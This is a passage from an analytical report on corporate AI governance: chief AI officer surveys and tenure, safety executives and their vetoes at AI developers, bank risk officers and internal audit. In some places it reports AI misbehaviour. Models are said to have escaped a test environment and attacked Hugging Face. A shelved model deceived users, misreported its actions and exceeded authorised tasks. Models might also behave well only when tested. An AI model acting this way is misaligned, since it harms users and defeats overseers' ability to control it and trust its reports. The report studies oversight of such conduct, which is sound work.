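Most of The Official Board's companies are much smaller than IBM's, and smaller companies appoint fewer AI executives. The Official Board counted about 14,000 executives with any digital, data or AI role, so at least 31,000 of its 45,000 companies had no such executive near the top. A survey of companies like these could hardly reach IBM's 76%, however loosely it defined the job. Size can't explain the gap between IBM's figure and the Fortune 500's, because Fortune 500 companies are at least as large as IBM's typical respondent and, going by Schmitt's odds ratios, should be more likely to have a chief AI officer. IBM's sample also covers more countries and includes government bodies,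 some of which must appoint one. Those differences could account for some of the gap, but IBM (2026) found a lower share, 67%, among 100 CEOs in the Middle East, where the United Arab Emirates has placed chief AI officers throughout its government.

The number of chief AI officers depends heavily on which roles count. Including combined titles raises the Fortune 500 figure from 4.8% to as much as 15.6%. Schmitt's count would grow by a fifth if he included heads of AI, and by much more if he included vice presidents and directors. Title counts also miss companies where several executives share the work through a committee, which Schmitt has to classify as having no AI executive. A CEO answering a survey could reasonably count any of these arrangements as having a chief AI officer.

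People use the term "chief AI officer" loosely. IBM's *The rise and ROI of the chief AI officer*, an article on the company's website, lists Nike among the businesses that have one, but later gives the Nike executive's title as global head of data and AI. Under Schmitt's rule, that person isn't at chief level. No one at IBM itself has the title, but several of its staff named Joanne Wright, who runs transformation and operations, as the equivalent. When an IBM writer asked her whether she was in effect the chief AI officer, she replied, "Yes and no," so IBM could honestly answer a survey question about having one either way.

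Surveys may overstate how many firms have a chief AI officer because of who answers them. A CEO has some reason to say that somebody is in charge of AI, since admitting the opposite sounds careless, and people who agree to answer a long survey about AI may be more interested in it than most. The problem of who responds is clearer in the AI & Data Leadership Executive Benchmark Survey, an annual study of large companies. *The State of AI*, JD Supra's summary of the 2026 edition, reports that 90% of nearly 110 companies had a chief data officer. But the respondents were chief data, analytics and AI officers, according to *Survey Finds Corporate AI Adoption Moves From Experimentation to Deployment at Scale* (Werner, 2026). Bean, who runs the survey, describes it as a study of the most senior data leaders. A company without such a leader would rarely receive the questionnaire, so the 90% can't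 be a fair estimate for large companies in general. A share of chief AI officers taken from the same respondents would have the same fault.

BoardEx favours listed companies and large private organisations, and it surely misses people. Schmitt counts only 90 organisations with a dedicated chief AI officer at the end of 2025, while The Official Board had found 286 people with the title two months earlier. His data on chief data officers also look incomplete. He finds a data or digital chief in only 3% of US firm-years, and at 19% of the companies that appointed an AI executive, which are mostly large. The difference between that 19% and the survey's 90% comes partly from the survey's choice of respondents, and probably also from gaps in the database.

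Missing records still can't explain the gap with IBM's figure. In a sample of 2,000, 76% is 1,520 organisations, nearly six times as many as Schmitt found worldwide. Nearly four fifths of IBM's respondents lead listed companies, which BoardEx covers best. Even if every unlisted organisation in the sample had a chief AI officer, more than 1,000 listed ones would also need one to reach 76%. BoardEx would have to be missing most of them, and ProfessionLens's data would need a similar error for the best-known companies in America.

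The 76% most likely means that three quarters of CEOs at large organisations think someone there fills the role, whatever that person's title. Far fewer companies have an actual chief AI officer, probably between 5% and 16% of the largest US companies and less than 1% of companies with revenue above $100 million. These estimates could be out of date within a year.

The growth from 26% to 76% is even less reliable than the level. The 26% comes from a different study, in which IBM approached more than 2,300 organisations while looking for chief AI officers to interview. In that study, IBM put the 2023 share at 11%. Because the respondents and method both changed between the two surveys, IBM can't tell how much of the 50-point rise is real. Schmitt's count of chief-level AI executives did rise by about a third in the first seven months of 2026, which is fast but far short of a threefold increase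 in a year. The Official Board says AI roles near the top grew sixfold in the 16 months to October 2025, though from a tiny base. It projects more than 9,000 vice presidents of AI by early 2027 by assuming that the same monthly growth continues, which is an unreliable way to forecast from such a low starting point.

IBM also sells AI consulting, and in its study it tells CEOs without a chief AI officer to "appoint one now". Its numbers may still be accurate, but they are worth checking against a second source before anyone repeats them.

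### How long chief AI officers stay

Forbes published a claim in 2025 that chief AI officer positions "frequently dissolve within two years". Schmitt found no systematic evidence for it and shows how a careless calculation could lead to that conclusion.

Suppose five companies appoint chief AI officers. One leaves after 10 months and another after 16. The other three are still in the job after 12, 24 and 30 months. The median of the finished terms is 13 months, but that excludes the three still in the job, two of whom have already served longer than either of those who left.

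The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each person for as long as they have been observed. One of the five officers leaves at month 10, so 80% remain. The officer with 12 months' service is not counted at month 16, because nobody knows yet whether she will stay that long. One of the other three leaves that month, so two thirds of them remain. Multiplying 80% by two thirds gives an estimate that 53% of officers last beyond month 16. Nobody else has left by month 30, so the estimated median term is longer than 30 months.

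Schmitt's real figures show the same pattern. Of the 177 terms of dedicated chief AI officers in his data, only 43 have ended. Those 43 lasted a median of 16 months, close to what the press has reported. When the terms still running are included, the estimated median is 37 months, and about 74% of officers are still in the job after two years. For hybrid titles, the estimated median is 48 months.

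The 37-month figure depends on rather few people, because only officers who started by July 2023 could have served that long by August 2026, and most started later. Companies that appointed a chief AI officer before it was fashionable may have had better reasons or chosen more carefully. Officers appointed in the rush of 2025 could leave sooner, but it is too early for the method to show that. The two-year figure is more reliable because more officers have had time to reach it.

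Schmitt also draws a conclusion about how long the position itself lasts. A position lasts at least as long as its holder stays in it, so if 74% of officers are still there after two years, companies can have abolished at most 26% of the positions by then. This holds if the records are right, but a database that records departures late would overstate how many officers remain. A company could also take away an officer's budget and decision-making power without changing the title, leaving the position in name only.

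Of 310 organisations that have ever had a chief-level AI executive, 52 (17%) had none in August 2026. Schmitt says the posts may have been abolished, the database may have missed successors, or its records may be late, and that it isn't possible to tell which from titles.

He records 76 finished terms at chief level, counting dedicated and hybrid roles together. The 52 organisations that once had such an executive and no longer do must each account for at least one of those terms. So at least 52 of the 76 departures, or 68%, were at organisations that now have nobody recorded in the role. Companies usually don't seem to replace a chief AI officer who leaves, or at least haven't yet.

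If the same proportion held for dedicated officers who leave within two years, roughly 18% of their posts would be empty by then. That is well below what "frequently" suggests, but close enough to Schmitt's ceiling of 26% that the ceiling is not very reassuring. The overall figure of 17% also makes the role look more stable than it is, because so many posts are new, and a company that appointed its first chief AI officer in the spring of 2026 has hardly had time to lose one. Companies could shrink the number by finding successors, but nobody will know for a couple of years.

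A company can't rely on a chief AI officer for safety if the post disappears when its holder leaves. If the officer had promised to recheck a hiring system every quarter, for example, the checks would stop unless someone else took them over. Tim Crawford, who advises chief information officers, compared the current enthusiasm for chief AI officers, in an interview with IBM, to the rise of chief digital officers a decade ago, when the work often fell back on the chief information officer.

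Few organisations have switched between a hybrid title and a dedicated officer. Three have moved from hybrid to dedicated and four have moved the other way. This does not yet support Schmitt's prediction that hybrid arrangements will be replaced by dedicated ones, although he has followed the typical organisation for only about two years.

### Whether firms with a chief AI officer do better

IBM's 2025 study reports that organisations with a chief AI officer get a 10% greater return on their AI spending. If other companies earned 20 cents on the dollar, this would presumably mean 22 cents. Chief AI officers who run AI from the centre, or through a central team with branches in each business unit, reported returns 36% higher than those with decentralised arrangements.

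The evidence behind these numbers is weak. According to its method note, IBM's *CAIOs Key to AI Success* (2025) surveyed chief AI officers "or equivalent". The note doesn't explain where the figures for organisations without such an officer came from. The officers had an interest in reporting good results, and 68% of them said they start AI projects even when they can't assess the impact. It is hard to see how they could measure their returns precisely enough to detect a difference of a tenth.

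The 36% is also hard to attribute to central teams. IBM notes that organisations tend to centralise as they move from small trials to large-scale use, so a company that has already found profitable uses for AI is more likely to have both a central team and high returns, even if the team contributed nothing.

A year later, IBM put the advantage of having a chief AI officer at 5%. The two figures may not be comparable, but one would expect a fall if unusually capable companies had adopted the role first and ordinary ones later. According to the article, the difference comes from how a company organises and governs AI, not from the title. IBM also announced that some companies had put 10% more AI projects into use across the business, a result that is easy to misread as an effect of the role. Those companies were redesigning their whole top management, and the chief AI officer is only one component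 of the score. In the full study, the institute says readers should treat its findings as "directional insights, not causal relationships".

The research company Futurum Group also found that a chief AI officer was the main decision-maker on AI at 29.4% of the most advanced organisations in its survey and 11.5% of the rest. It reports that this held across company sizes and sectors, so neither explains the difference. The most advanced group had 109 members, 13.3% of the sample, so the survey covered about 820 organisations. That means a chief AI officer was the main decision-maker at about 32 of the advanced organisations and about 82 of the others. Most organisations with a chief AI officer in charge of AI were therefore not among the most advanced.

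Fortune (2026) reports on a survey of 1,006 senior executives by the AI strategist Srinivasan and Thomas Davenport of Babson College. Among companies that made the chief financial officer responsible for getting value from AI, 76% achieved a great deal of it, well above the share for any other role. By the reasoning that supports chief AI officers, companies should put the finance chief in charge instead. But only 2% of respondents, about 20 people, were at companies that had done so, and 76% of that group is about 15. Companies that put finance in charge of AI may also be the ones that measure their results carefully, or the ones with results worth measuring.

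None of these studies separates the effect of the role from the effect of the kind of company that creates it. Schmitt's odds ratios show how large that problem is. Companies that appoint AI executives are bigger, more often in technology, and more likely to have a data or digital chief already, so they would probably do better with AI than their competitors even without an AI executive. Success with AI could also come before the appointment, since a company whose trials are going well has a reason to hire someone to run them.

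A better study would track companies before and after the appointment and compare them with similar companies that hadn't made one. Schmitt lists methods of this kind for future researchers. A study of appointments unrelated to a company's prospects would be better still, for example under a law that required some firms to have a chief AI officer but exempted others just below a size limit. With only 70 first appointments among US companies in ten years, a researcher would struggle to detect a modest effect either way.

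All these studies also measure commercial success, using returns, projects in use and "maturity", so a chief AI officer who cancelled a dangerous project would count as having failed. None compares how often AI systems cause harm at companies with and without the role.

### Executives who can't say who is in charge

A clear title might be worth having even without proof of better returns, if it settled who makes the decisions. *Companies are spending trillions on AI* (Gerut, Fortune, August 2026) reports a survey suggesting that this is often unsettled. The consulting firm Pearl Meyer asked 116 directors, CEOs, other senior executives and managers below them whether it was consistently clear which executive or team makes decisions about AI.

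Among senior executives, 34% said yes, compared with 53% of directors and 57% of managers below the top level. Gerut points out that the executives most likely to deal with AI day to day were the least convinced that anyone was responsible for the decisions. This is worrying for oversight, because directors who think the matter is settled have little reason to ask about it.

The survey is small, so its percentages are imprecise. If the four groups were the same size, each would have 29 members, and 34% would be ten people. The margin of error would then be about plus or minus 17 percentage points, so the gap between executives and their subordinates might be much smaller than it appears, or might not exist. Directors may also be wrong because they never hear about real disputes that executives see.

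IBM (2026) reported in June that, in a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives, two thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers were accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. This fits IBM's own 76% figure for chief AI officers only if many of those officers work alongside executives who are still held accountable, or if many have only the title.

IBM's advice to CEOs could add to the confusion. It recommends giving the chief AI officer authority over priorities, standards and the release of funding, while the heads of business units stay accountable for results. This separates promoting AI from profiting from it, and control of funding would give the officer a way to stop a project. But once a system is running and doing harm, the officer may have no more funding to withhold, and the head of the business unit has results to protect. IBM does tell CEOs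 to settle who decides what before changing the organisation chart. A board could check whether they have done so by asking each executive separately who can switch off a particular AI system and comparing the answers.

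## Executives whose main job is AI safety

One way to settle who can switch off a dangerous AI system is to give that power to an executive with no other job. Proposals for such a post use several titles, including "chief AI safety officer" and "chief risk officer", which comes from banking. Some developers have invented their own, such as responsible scaling officer and head of preparedness. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) surveyed 51 specialists from AI developers, universities and civil society about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. On average, respondents agreed with all 50, including having a chief risk officer. Because they didn't have to choose between the practices, the survey gives little idea of how much a company should give up to have this officer.

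### What the post adds to a chief AI officer

A safety executive is responsible only for the risks of AI, unlike the chief AI officer (CAIO) in the Japan AI Safety Institute's guidebook, who is also responsible for its value. If a retailer's CAIO and head of human resources both want to keep a hiring system running, the safety executive is the senior person with no stake in keeping it.

Schmitt argues that AI needs one executive who answers for all of it, which seems to count against adding a second office. A chief AI officer and a safety executive who both "oversee AI" would split that responsibility again. They can work side by side if they have different kinds of powers. The chief AI officer would propose and run AI projects and answer for any harm they do. The safety executive could refuse a project or attach conditions to it but could not start one.

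To refuse approval sensibly, a safety executive needs to read the raw test records, order further tests and employ people who can run them. In a company that only uses AI, most of the test evidence belongs to the supplier, so she would have to see the contract before anyone signs it and insist on a right to the supplier's results.

The safety executive also needs regularly scheduled meetings with directors without the CEO present. If she has to ask for a special meeting, the request will look like an accusation, and she will put it off.

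Protection from dismissal is harder to arrange. In 2004 the British bank HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk. He later told Parliament that he had lost his job for warning that the bank was selling too aggressively. HBOS denied this, and an investigation by its auditor, KPMG, supported the bank. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008, but outsiders still can't be sure why Moore was dismissed. A company could avoid that doubt by letting only a board committee dismiss the safety executive and by publishing the reasons.

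European data protection law already protects a similar post, the data protection officer. A company may not dismiss or penalise this officer for doing the job, and the officer reports directly to the highest level of management but can only advise. Computer Weekly's *The rise (or not) of AI ethics officers* cites a survey in which 51% of organisations regarded AI compliance as the data protection officer's responsibility. Brandon Purcell of the research firm Forrester told the magazine that most of these officers don't know enough about how suppliers train and evaluate models. A safety executive would benefit from the same legal protection but would need more authority and more expertise in AI.

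The last power is a veto. Ryan Mangan, who founded the software company EfficientEther, told Computer Weekly that without a veto the title risks being "just another mid-tier badge". A veto needs limits that everyone knows in advance. The European Banking Authority tells banks that if they give their head of risk a veto, they should specify which decisions it covers, how managers can appeal and how the board gets involved.

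For AI, the most important limit on the veto is when it begins. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A veto over releases would not have prevented this. At a developer of models this capable, the safety executive would need a say before staff run a risky test or give a model access to the company's own systems.

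### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic's responsible scaling officer comes closest to having these powers. The company created the role in its first responsible scaling policy in 2023. Under the 2025 version, the officer approved relevant decisions on training and releasing models, made sure the work had enough resources and received anonymous reports of staff breaking the policy. The officer still shares the main decision with the CEO. Stelling and colleagues found that Anthropic was the only one of twelve developers with such an officer. They gave Anthropic 75% on that criterion, partly because it was unclear whether the officer made decisions in the first line of defence or challenged them from the second.

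Anthropic's choice of Responsible Scaling Officer suggests that the role belongs to the first line of defence, with the people who build the models. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, reported that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over the post from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reading of the February 2026 policy, lists the "CSO" as one of the veto points on big capability advances, which suggests that Kaplan still held the post then. If so, the person who approves Anthropic's models on safety grounds also has a senior part in making them more capable, and safety is an additional duty for him rather than his main job.

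Kaplan is hard to dismiss because he is one of the seven founders who together control just over half of the general votes. A CEO who wanted to remove him would need support from the others. An outsider in the same post would have much less protection. Kaplan also understands the models and probably hears about worrying results sooner than an outsider would.

But his financial interest is very large. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO* reports that he holds 242.4 million shares and that Dario Amodei, the CEO, holds roughly 240.6 million, so each dollar change in the share price changes Kaplan's wealth by about $242 million. The two men jointly decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and they stand to gain almost equally from releasing it. They would also lose almost equally in a disaster that ruined the company, but a disaster that mainly hurt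 other people would affect them much less.

Anthropic added a partial check in April 2026, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to request outside review of Risk Reports and to receive regular briefings, according to the company's record of policy changes. A stronger check would be a second safety signature from someone who is chosen by the trustees and owns no shares in the company. Anthropic could add this without removing any of Kaplan's responsibilities.

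### OpenAI's safety leads since 2023

OpenAI has had more safety posts than Anthropic and has changed the people in them more often. Its most important safety posts are the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems. The first leads testing for catastrophic risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The second has a broader job that includes how models behave with ordinary users.

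| Period | Head of preparedness | Head of safety systems |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Madry | Lilian Weng |
| July 2024 to mid-2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Weng | Weng, then Johannes Heidecke |
| Mid-2025 to February 2026 | No permanent head | Heidecke |
| February to July 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro | Heidecke |
| Since July 2026 | Disputed | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head |

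Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the Preparedness team from its creation until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning. Candela took over, and by July 2025 he had left the team to run recruiting. Both men stayed at the company, and nothing suggests that OpenAI moved either of them for refusing a release. But the team then had no permanent head for about half a year, starting in the month OpenAI first treated a product as High risk for biological weapons. Other people kept testing models during that time.

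OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025 and filled the post in February. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Sam Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" and planned to work with him on changes across the company. Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic, warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". The announcement described his experience and the dangers but did not mention any power to stop a model. Under the published framework, the head of preparedness could advise, but the CEO or his delegate would decide.

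In July 2026, Heidecke announced that he was leaving, and OpenAI reorganised its safety work again. The safety teams moved under Mia Glaese, who received the new title of vice president of research and safety, and Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to her. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

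Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave his reasons in a memo that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes. He wrote that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster, which made it harder to coordinate safety work. He also wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct part in decisions about models and launches. Earlier involvement is an advantage because a safety team that sees a model a week before launch can usually only add filters or ask for a delay. But the arrangement also means that the people judging a model report to the side of the company that builds it. Under the IIA's three lines model, they would be first-line staff, and OpenAI would need a separate second line to challenge them.

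The press reported the reorganisation on 10 July, and OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, so the reorganisation can't have been a response to it. The attack, OpenAI's worst publicly known safety failure, happened while one head of safety was leaving and an interim one was taking over.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company had not disbanded the team and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The spokesperson did not mention a head of preparedness. The two accounts differ mainly on whether this arrangement still amounts to a team.

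Constantin thinks the loss is that no single team now has the whole picture. That matters because dangerous abilities can combine. A model that can break into computers and also conceals its actions is more dangerous than either result suggests alone, and two specialists could each judge their half acceptable. If every specialist reports to Jain, she has to put the results together. She would need time, access to everyone's results and someone to take over when she is away.

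Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026) lists other departures, including that of Joshua Achiam, who had led teams on safety and on keeping the company to its mission. He left in July after nearly nine years and said he could see a way to work on AI safety from outside a leading laboratory. Many commercial executives also left OpenAI in 2026, so the departures weren't limited to safety staff. High turnover does more harm in a safety post, though, because the holder's authority depends partly on knowing which past assurances proved wrong. Most of the chief AI officers in Schmitt's data stayed for two years, but neither of OpenAI's first two heads of preparedness did.

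### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before its annual developer conference was due to begin, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch the model in October.

Jain said OpenAI shelved the model because it deceived users more often than GPT-6 Astra had and, in some tests, did not accurately report what it had done, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, Reporter.gr's Greek account of Jain's interview with the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools and services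 when this might have been unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at completing long tasks without help and less "lazy", meaning that it gave up less easily when it met an obstacle.

Jain said that safety always involves a trade-off, in this case between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it persistent enough to be useful. The head of safety was therefore weighing usefulness as well as danger, which is reasonable, since people would soon stop using a model that asked permission for everything. But if the safety executive compromises before speaking to the CEO, somebody else has to make the full case for caution.

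Both of Jain's reasons concerned how the model behaved, not whether it could do enough damage to cross a capability threshold. She said that it had fallen short of the company's "bar" for release, so OpenAI can reject a model that its thresholds would allow. But outsiders can't check a bar that the company describes only as "extremely high". In a statement to CNBC, quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Jain used that phrase for models the company ships to users. She said OpenAI also wants its internal development to be safe, but her wording suggests a lower standard there.

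The press accounts attribute the decision to OpenAI and the explanation to Jain. They leave open whether she recommended the decision, whether she could have insisted on it and whether the Foundation's safety committee took part. The case is good evidence that poor safety results can stop a release at a leading developer, but much weaker evidence that a safety executive can stop one against the CEO's wishes, because Altman seems to have agreed with the decision. He had called for slower AI development that same month.

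The refusal also required fairly little sacrifice from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, the company had released two smaller GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said that more were coming soon. After a summer of incidents, a model that exceeded its authority could have seriously damaged the company. A harder test would be a decision about a flagship model with no substitute, just after a rival had released a better one.

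### Pay and commercial pressure

A safety executive's pay can discourage her from using her veto, even if nobody tries to overrule it. Suppose she has $10 million in company shares and is considering delaying a model's release by a month. The delay would lower the share price by 1%, costing her $100,000, but would cut the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would halve the share price and cost her $5 million, so the lower risk is worth $50,000 to her. On average, she would be $50,000 better off if she released the model on schedule. If the accident would also cause $1 billion of damage to other people, the delay would save them $10 million on average, but her shares don't reflect that.

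Most safety executives probably don't base their decisions on the value of their own shares. But their colleagues own shares too, and are likely to resent a decision that lowers their value. OpenAI's 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness offered a salary of $555,000 plus shares. A company could instead pay its safety executive in cash and have a board committee set the amount. The US Federal Reserve has a similar rule for the largest banks, which must pay their chief risk officers in a way that is consistent with an objective assessment of risk. Fixed pay would make recruitment harder, because a very good candidate could earn far more elsewhere in the industry. Some would take the lower offer because they care about the work, and those are probably the people a board should want.

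A company has the most to lose from delay when the stakes are highest, so an executive who has blocked three minor products may still be overruled on a major one. The company can make this less likely by deciding in advance what the test results must show. If a model fails a published test, she can refuse by applying the rule, without having to persuade people who outrank her that her general unease is justified. She still needs some power to act on unease, since tests miss things, and letting her impose a short delay without proof would be a reasonable compromise.

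### Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Microsoft has had a chief responsible AI officer for years. In 2025 it was Natasha Crampton, a lawyer whose office wrote the company's internal rules and reviewed sensitive uses of AI. Microsoft's February 2025 frontier safety framework gave the final decision on a high-risk model to the executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates. The framework identified them by function, so outsiders could not tell whether Crampton would approve such a model or only advise on it.

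Google DeepMind divides responsibility for safety among councils. In 2025, Shane Legg, a co-founder and the company's chief AGI scientist, led its AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chaired another council. Both were senior, but they also had other jobs. Meta's February 2025 framework assigned the review of risk assessments to unnamed senior decision-makers. xAI's 2025 framework planned to assign one "risk owner" to each danger, much as Campos and colleagues recommend, but made nobody responsible for safety as a whole. Meta and xAI have both reorganised since, so these arrangements may have changed.

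| Company | Nearest office | What the holder may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible scaling officer | Decide, together with the CEO |
| OpenAI | Head of safety systems | Advise; the CEO or a delegate decides |
| Microsoft (2025) | Chief responsible AI officer | Set internal rules and review uses; executive officers decide on high-risk models |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Chairs of the safety councils | Decide or advise as members of a council |
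| Meta (2025) | None named | Senior decision-makers review risk assessments |
| xAI (2025) | Risk owners, planned | Manage one risk each |

Of the six companies, only Anthropic gives one named officer an explicit part in the decision, and that officer has another job.

### How many companies have such an executive

One web search and one news search for the exact title "chief AI safety officer" found no named holder and no systematic count. Two searches could easily have missed private companies, announcements in other languages and people with slightly different titles. The nearest result was a page from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, promoting a "fractional" chief AI safety officer, a part-time executive shared by several companies. Such an officer could draw up a company's rules and check its suppliers, but would be less useful if a system went wrong while they were working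 for another client.

Some companies have executives with related titles. Kelly Trindel, chief responsible AI officer at the business software company Workday, calls the role a strategic must-have in *The Rise of the C‑Suite Role AI-First Companies Can’t Ignore*. According to The Innovator, the consulting firm BCG created a chief AI ethics officer because it advises other companies on responsible AI and had to get its own practices in order. Both firms sell AI products or advice, so the appointments also reassure customers. That gives them a reason to create such jobs that a hospital or a supermarket lacks, though it doesn't make the jobs empty.

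Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that the role of chief AI ethics officer had not taken off outside large technology vendors, four years after the World Economic Forum called for it, even though 79% of executives said AI ethics was important to their approach. Isabella Grandi of the IT company NTT Data told the magazine that most firms add ethical oversight to someone's existing job, often in legal or data governance, with limited influence.

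Schmitt's count can't fill the gap because it relies on searching job titles for "AI", which misses titles such as responsible scaling officer, head of preparedness and head of safety systems. A chief responsible AI officer would probably count as an ordinary chief AI officer under his rules. A useful count would have to sort executives by their duties and by whether they can refuse a project, which requires reading policies as well as job titles.

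### What chief risk officers at banks suggest

Banks have had chief risk officers for long enough that researchers can compare results. In the best-known study, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli followed large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They statistically combined six measures of each bank's risk management into one index: whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was an executive officer, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, the ratio of the officer's pay to the CEO's, whether an independent director on the risk committee had financial experience, and how often the committee met.

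Ellul and Yerramilli measured a bank's "tail risk" by its share returns on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 or 13 days. Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. Three of the six points concern the officer's rank and pay, so a bank that appointed a junior risk officer to please its regulator would still score badly. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) similarly found that in the crisis of 2007–2008, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better than those whose officer reported to the CEO.

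Neither study proves that the officer made the bank safer. A cautious board might appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad loans for its own reasons. Ellul and Yerramilli compare each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between banks. But a bank that became more cautious under a new CEO could still improve on both measures.

By contrast, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found in *The Hazards of Expert Control* that banks increased their holdings of new and risky derivatives after appointing chief risk officers. Their sample covered more than 150 large US banks over the same years. They suggest that many of the officers saw their task as raising returns for shareholders and believed that good risk management allowed a bank to take more risk. They also suggest that trading managers became less careful because risk was now someone else's job.

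These findings don't necessarily conflict. Pernell and colleagues study what happens when a bank appoints a risk officer, while most of Ellul and Yerramilli's index measures the officer's standing. An officer might restrain traders if he or she has enough standing, and otherwise only reassure them. Holdings of new derivatives are also an imperfect measure of danger, because banks can use derivatives to protect themselves as well as to gamble.

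One worry about appointing an AI ethics officer is that other people will relax. Frank Buytendijk of the research firm Gartner told Computer Weekly that a company shouldn't come to believe that this officer is responsible for making the right ethical decisions. He wants the officer to chair an advisory board where managers can bring dilemmas and still control their projects. The boards he asked said that managers essentially never ignored their recommendations. But managers who volunteer a dilemma probably want advice, and the boards were judging their own influence, so their answers don't show that advice would be enough for a manager who preferred not to ask.

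A company can give its safety executive a veto and still hold managers responsible. The head of the product would first sign a statement explaining why the model is safe enough to release, and the safety executive would then approve or refuse. If the model later caused harm, the product head could not use that approval as a defense. The product head's bonus could depend on the statement's accuracy, and the board could compare past statements with what happened.

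The evidence from banks applies best to how people behave in companies. Executives in most industries ignore colleagues without rank, and there is no obvious reason why AI developers should be different. The size of the effect doesn't carry over. Researchers could measure risk at banks in ordinary times because banks lose some money every year and their share prices change every day. An AI developer might go ten years without a catastrophe whether its safety executive is good or bad.

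Share prices would also be the wrong measure for an AI developer because they reflect losses to shareholders, and an AI-assisted attack on a power grid would mainly hurt people who own no shares. A risk officer who protects the company could therefore do well by the standards of the bank studies and still accept too much danger to people outside it.

Large banks can neglect the post of chief risk officer even though their supervisors can ask why the last one left. Silicon Valley Bank went without a permanent chief risk officer for about eight months in 2022 and failed in March 2023. The risks that caused its failure had been building up before the vacancy, so an appointment in the summer of 2022 might not have saved it. An AI developer whose models change every few weeks could get into trouble much faster, so it has good reason to name a deputy with the same powers before the safety executive's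 post falls vacant.

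## Risk committees, internal audit and reporting upward

A safety executive can refuse a release only if she knows what is wrong with it. Engineers several levels below her often find the problem first, while running a test, and the directors above her may see only a short summary. Companies in older industries place committees, risk officers and auditors along this reporting line so that no single manager can hold back bad news. Most AI developers have publicly promised few of these arrangements.

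### Reporting lines at an AI developer

In his 2022 paper on the three lines model, Schuett starts with the people closest to the technology. In a research laboratory, the leader of each project is responsible for its risks. In a large technology company, the manager of each AI product is responsible, or the manager of the AI part if the product is mostly something else. For example, the research lead for WaveNet, a speech system inside Google Assistant, would be responsible for WaveNet's risks. The managers of broader fields are above them, and the executive in charge of research or products is at the top.

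These people have to look for risks as well as take them. Schuett suggests they use published lists of known dangers, databases of past accidents and war games. They then estimate how likely and how serious each risk is, and reduce it, for example by letting customers use a model only through an online service the company controls. They also report to the board, usually with a risk register, a running list of risks and what the company is doing about each.

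Schuett also wants the chief risk officer to report to both the CEO and the board's risk committee, so that directors don't hear only from the head of research. But the chief risk officer depends on what the research team shows her, so directors also need someone who can check the records.

In 2022 Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted the three lines model, although the big companies all seemed to have internal auditors. By contrast, in a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisations used the model, as did 96% of those at financial institutions.

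### What internal auditors would do

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that developers of the most capable models should have auditors who answer to the board, typically through its audit committee. When the chief risk officer tells directors how dangerous a model is, the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that judgement. If the risk officer reports that a model is of little use to hackers, for example, the auditor might add that the testers never gave the model the tools a real hacker would have.

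He gives four reasons why a developer's own tests might mislead. The company may not test for some abilities. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to what happens in the real world. The people who run the tests are often the people who built the model and want to release it. And a model might one day recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

Schuett leaves the auditors' daily work to later research, but his examples are enough to imagine one quarter at a developer planning an April release.

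In January, the auditors ask how the testing team chose its tests. They compare the list with what other developers run, which they can learn through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They find that nobody has checked whether the model can talk an office worker into giving up a password. In February, they try to predict later test results from the first ones. If their predictions are poor, the board should be careful about drawing conclusions from a handful of tests. They also sit in on a meeting about a worrying result. The team thinks it was a fluke and wants to rerun the test, so an auditor asks whether the team also reruns tests that the model passes.

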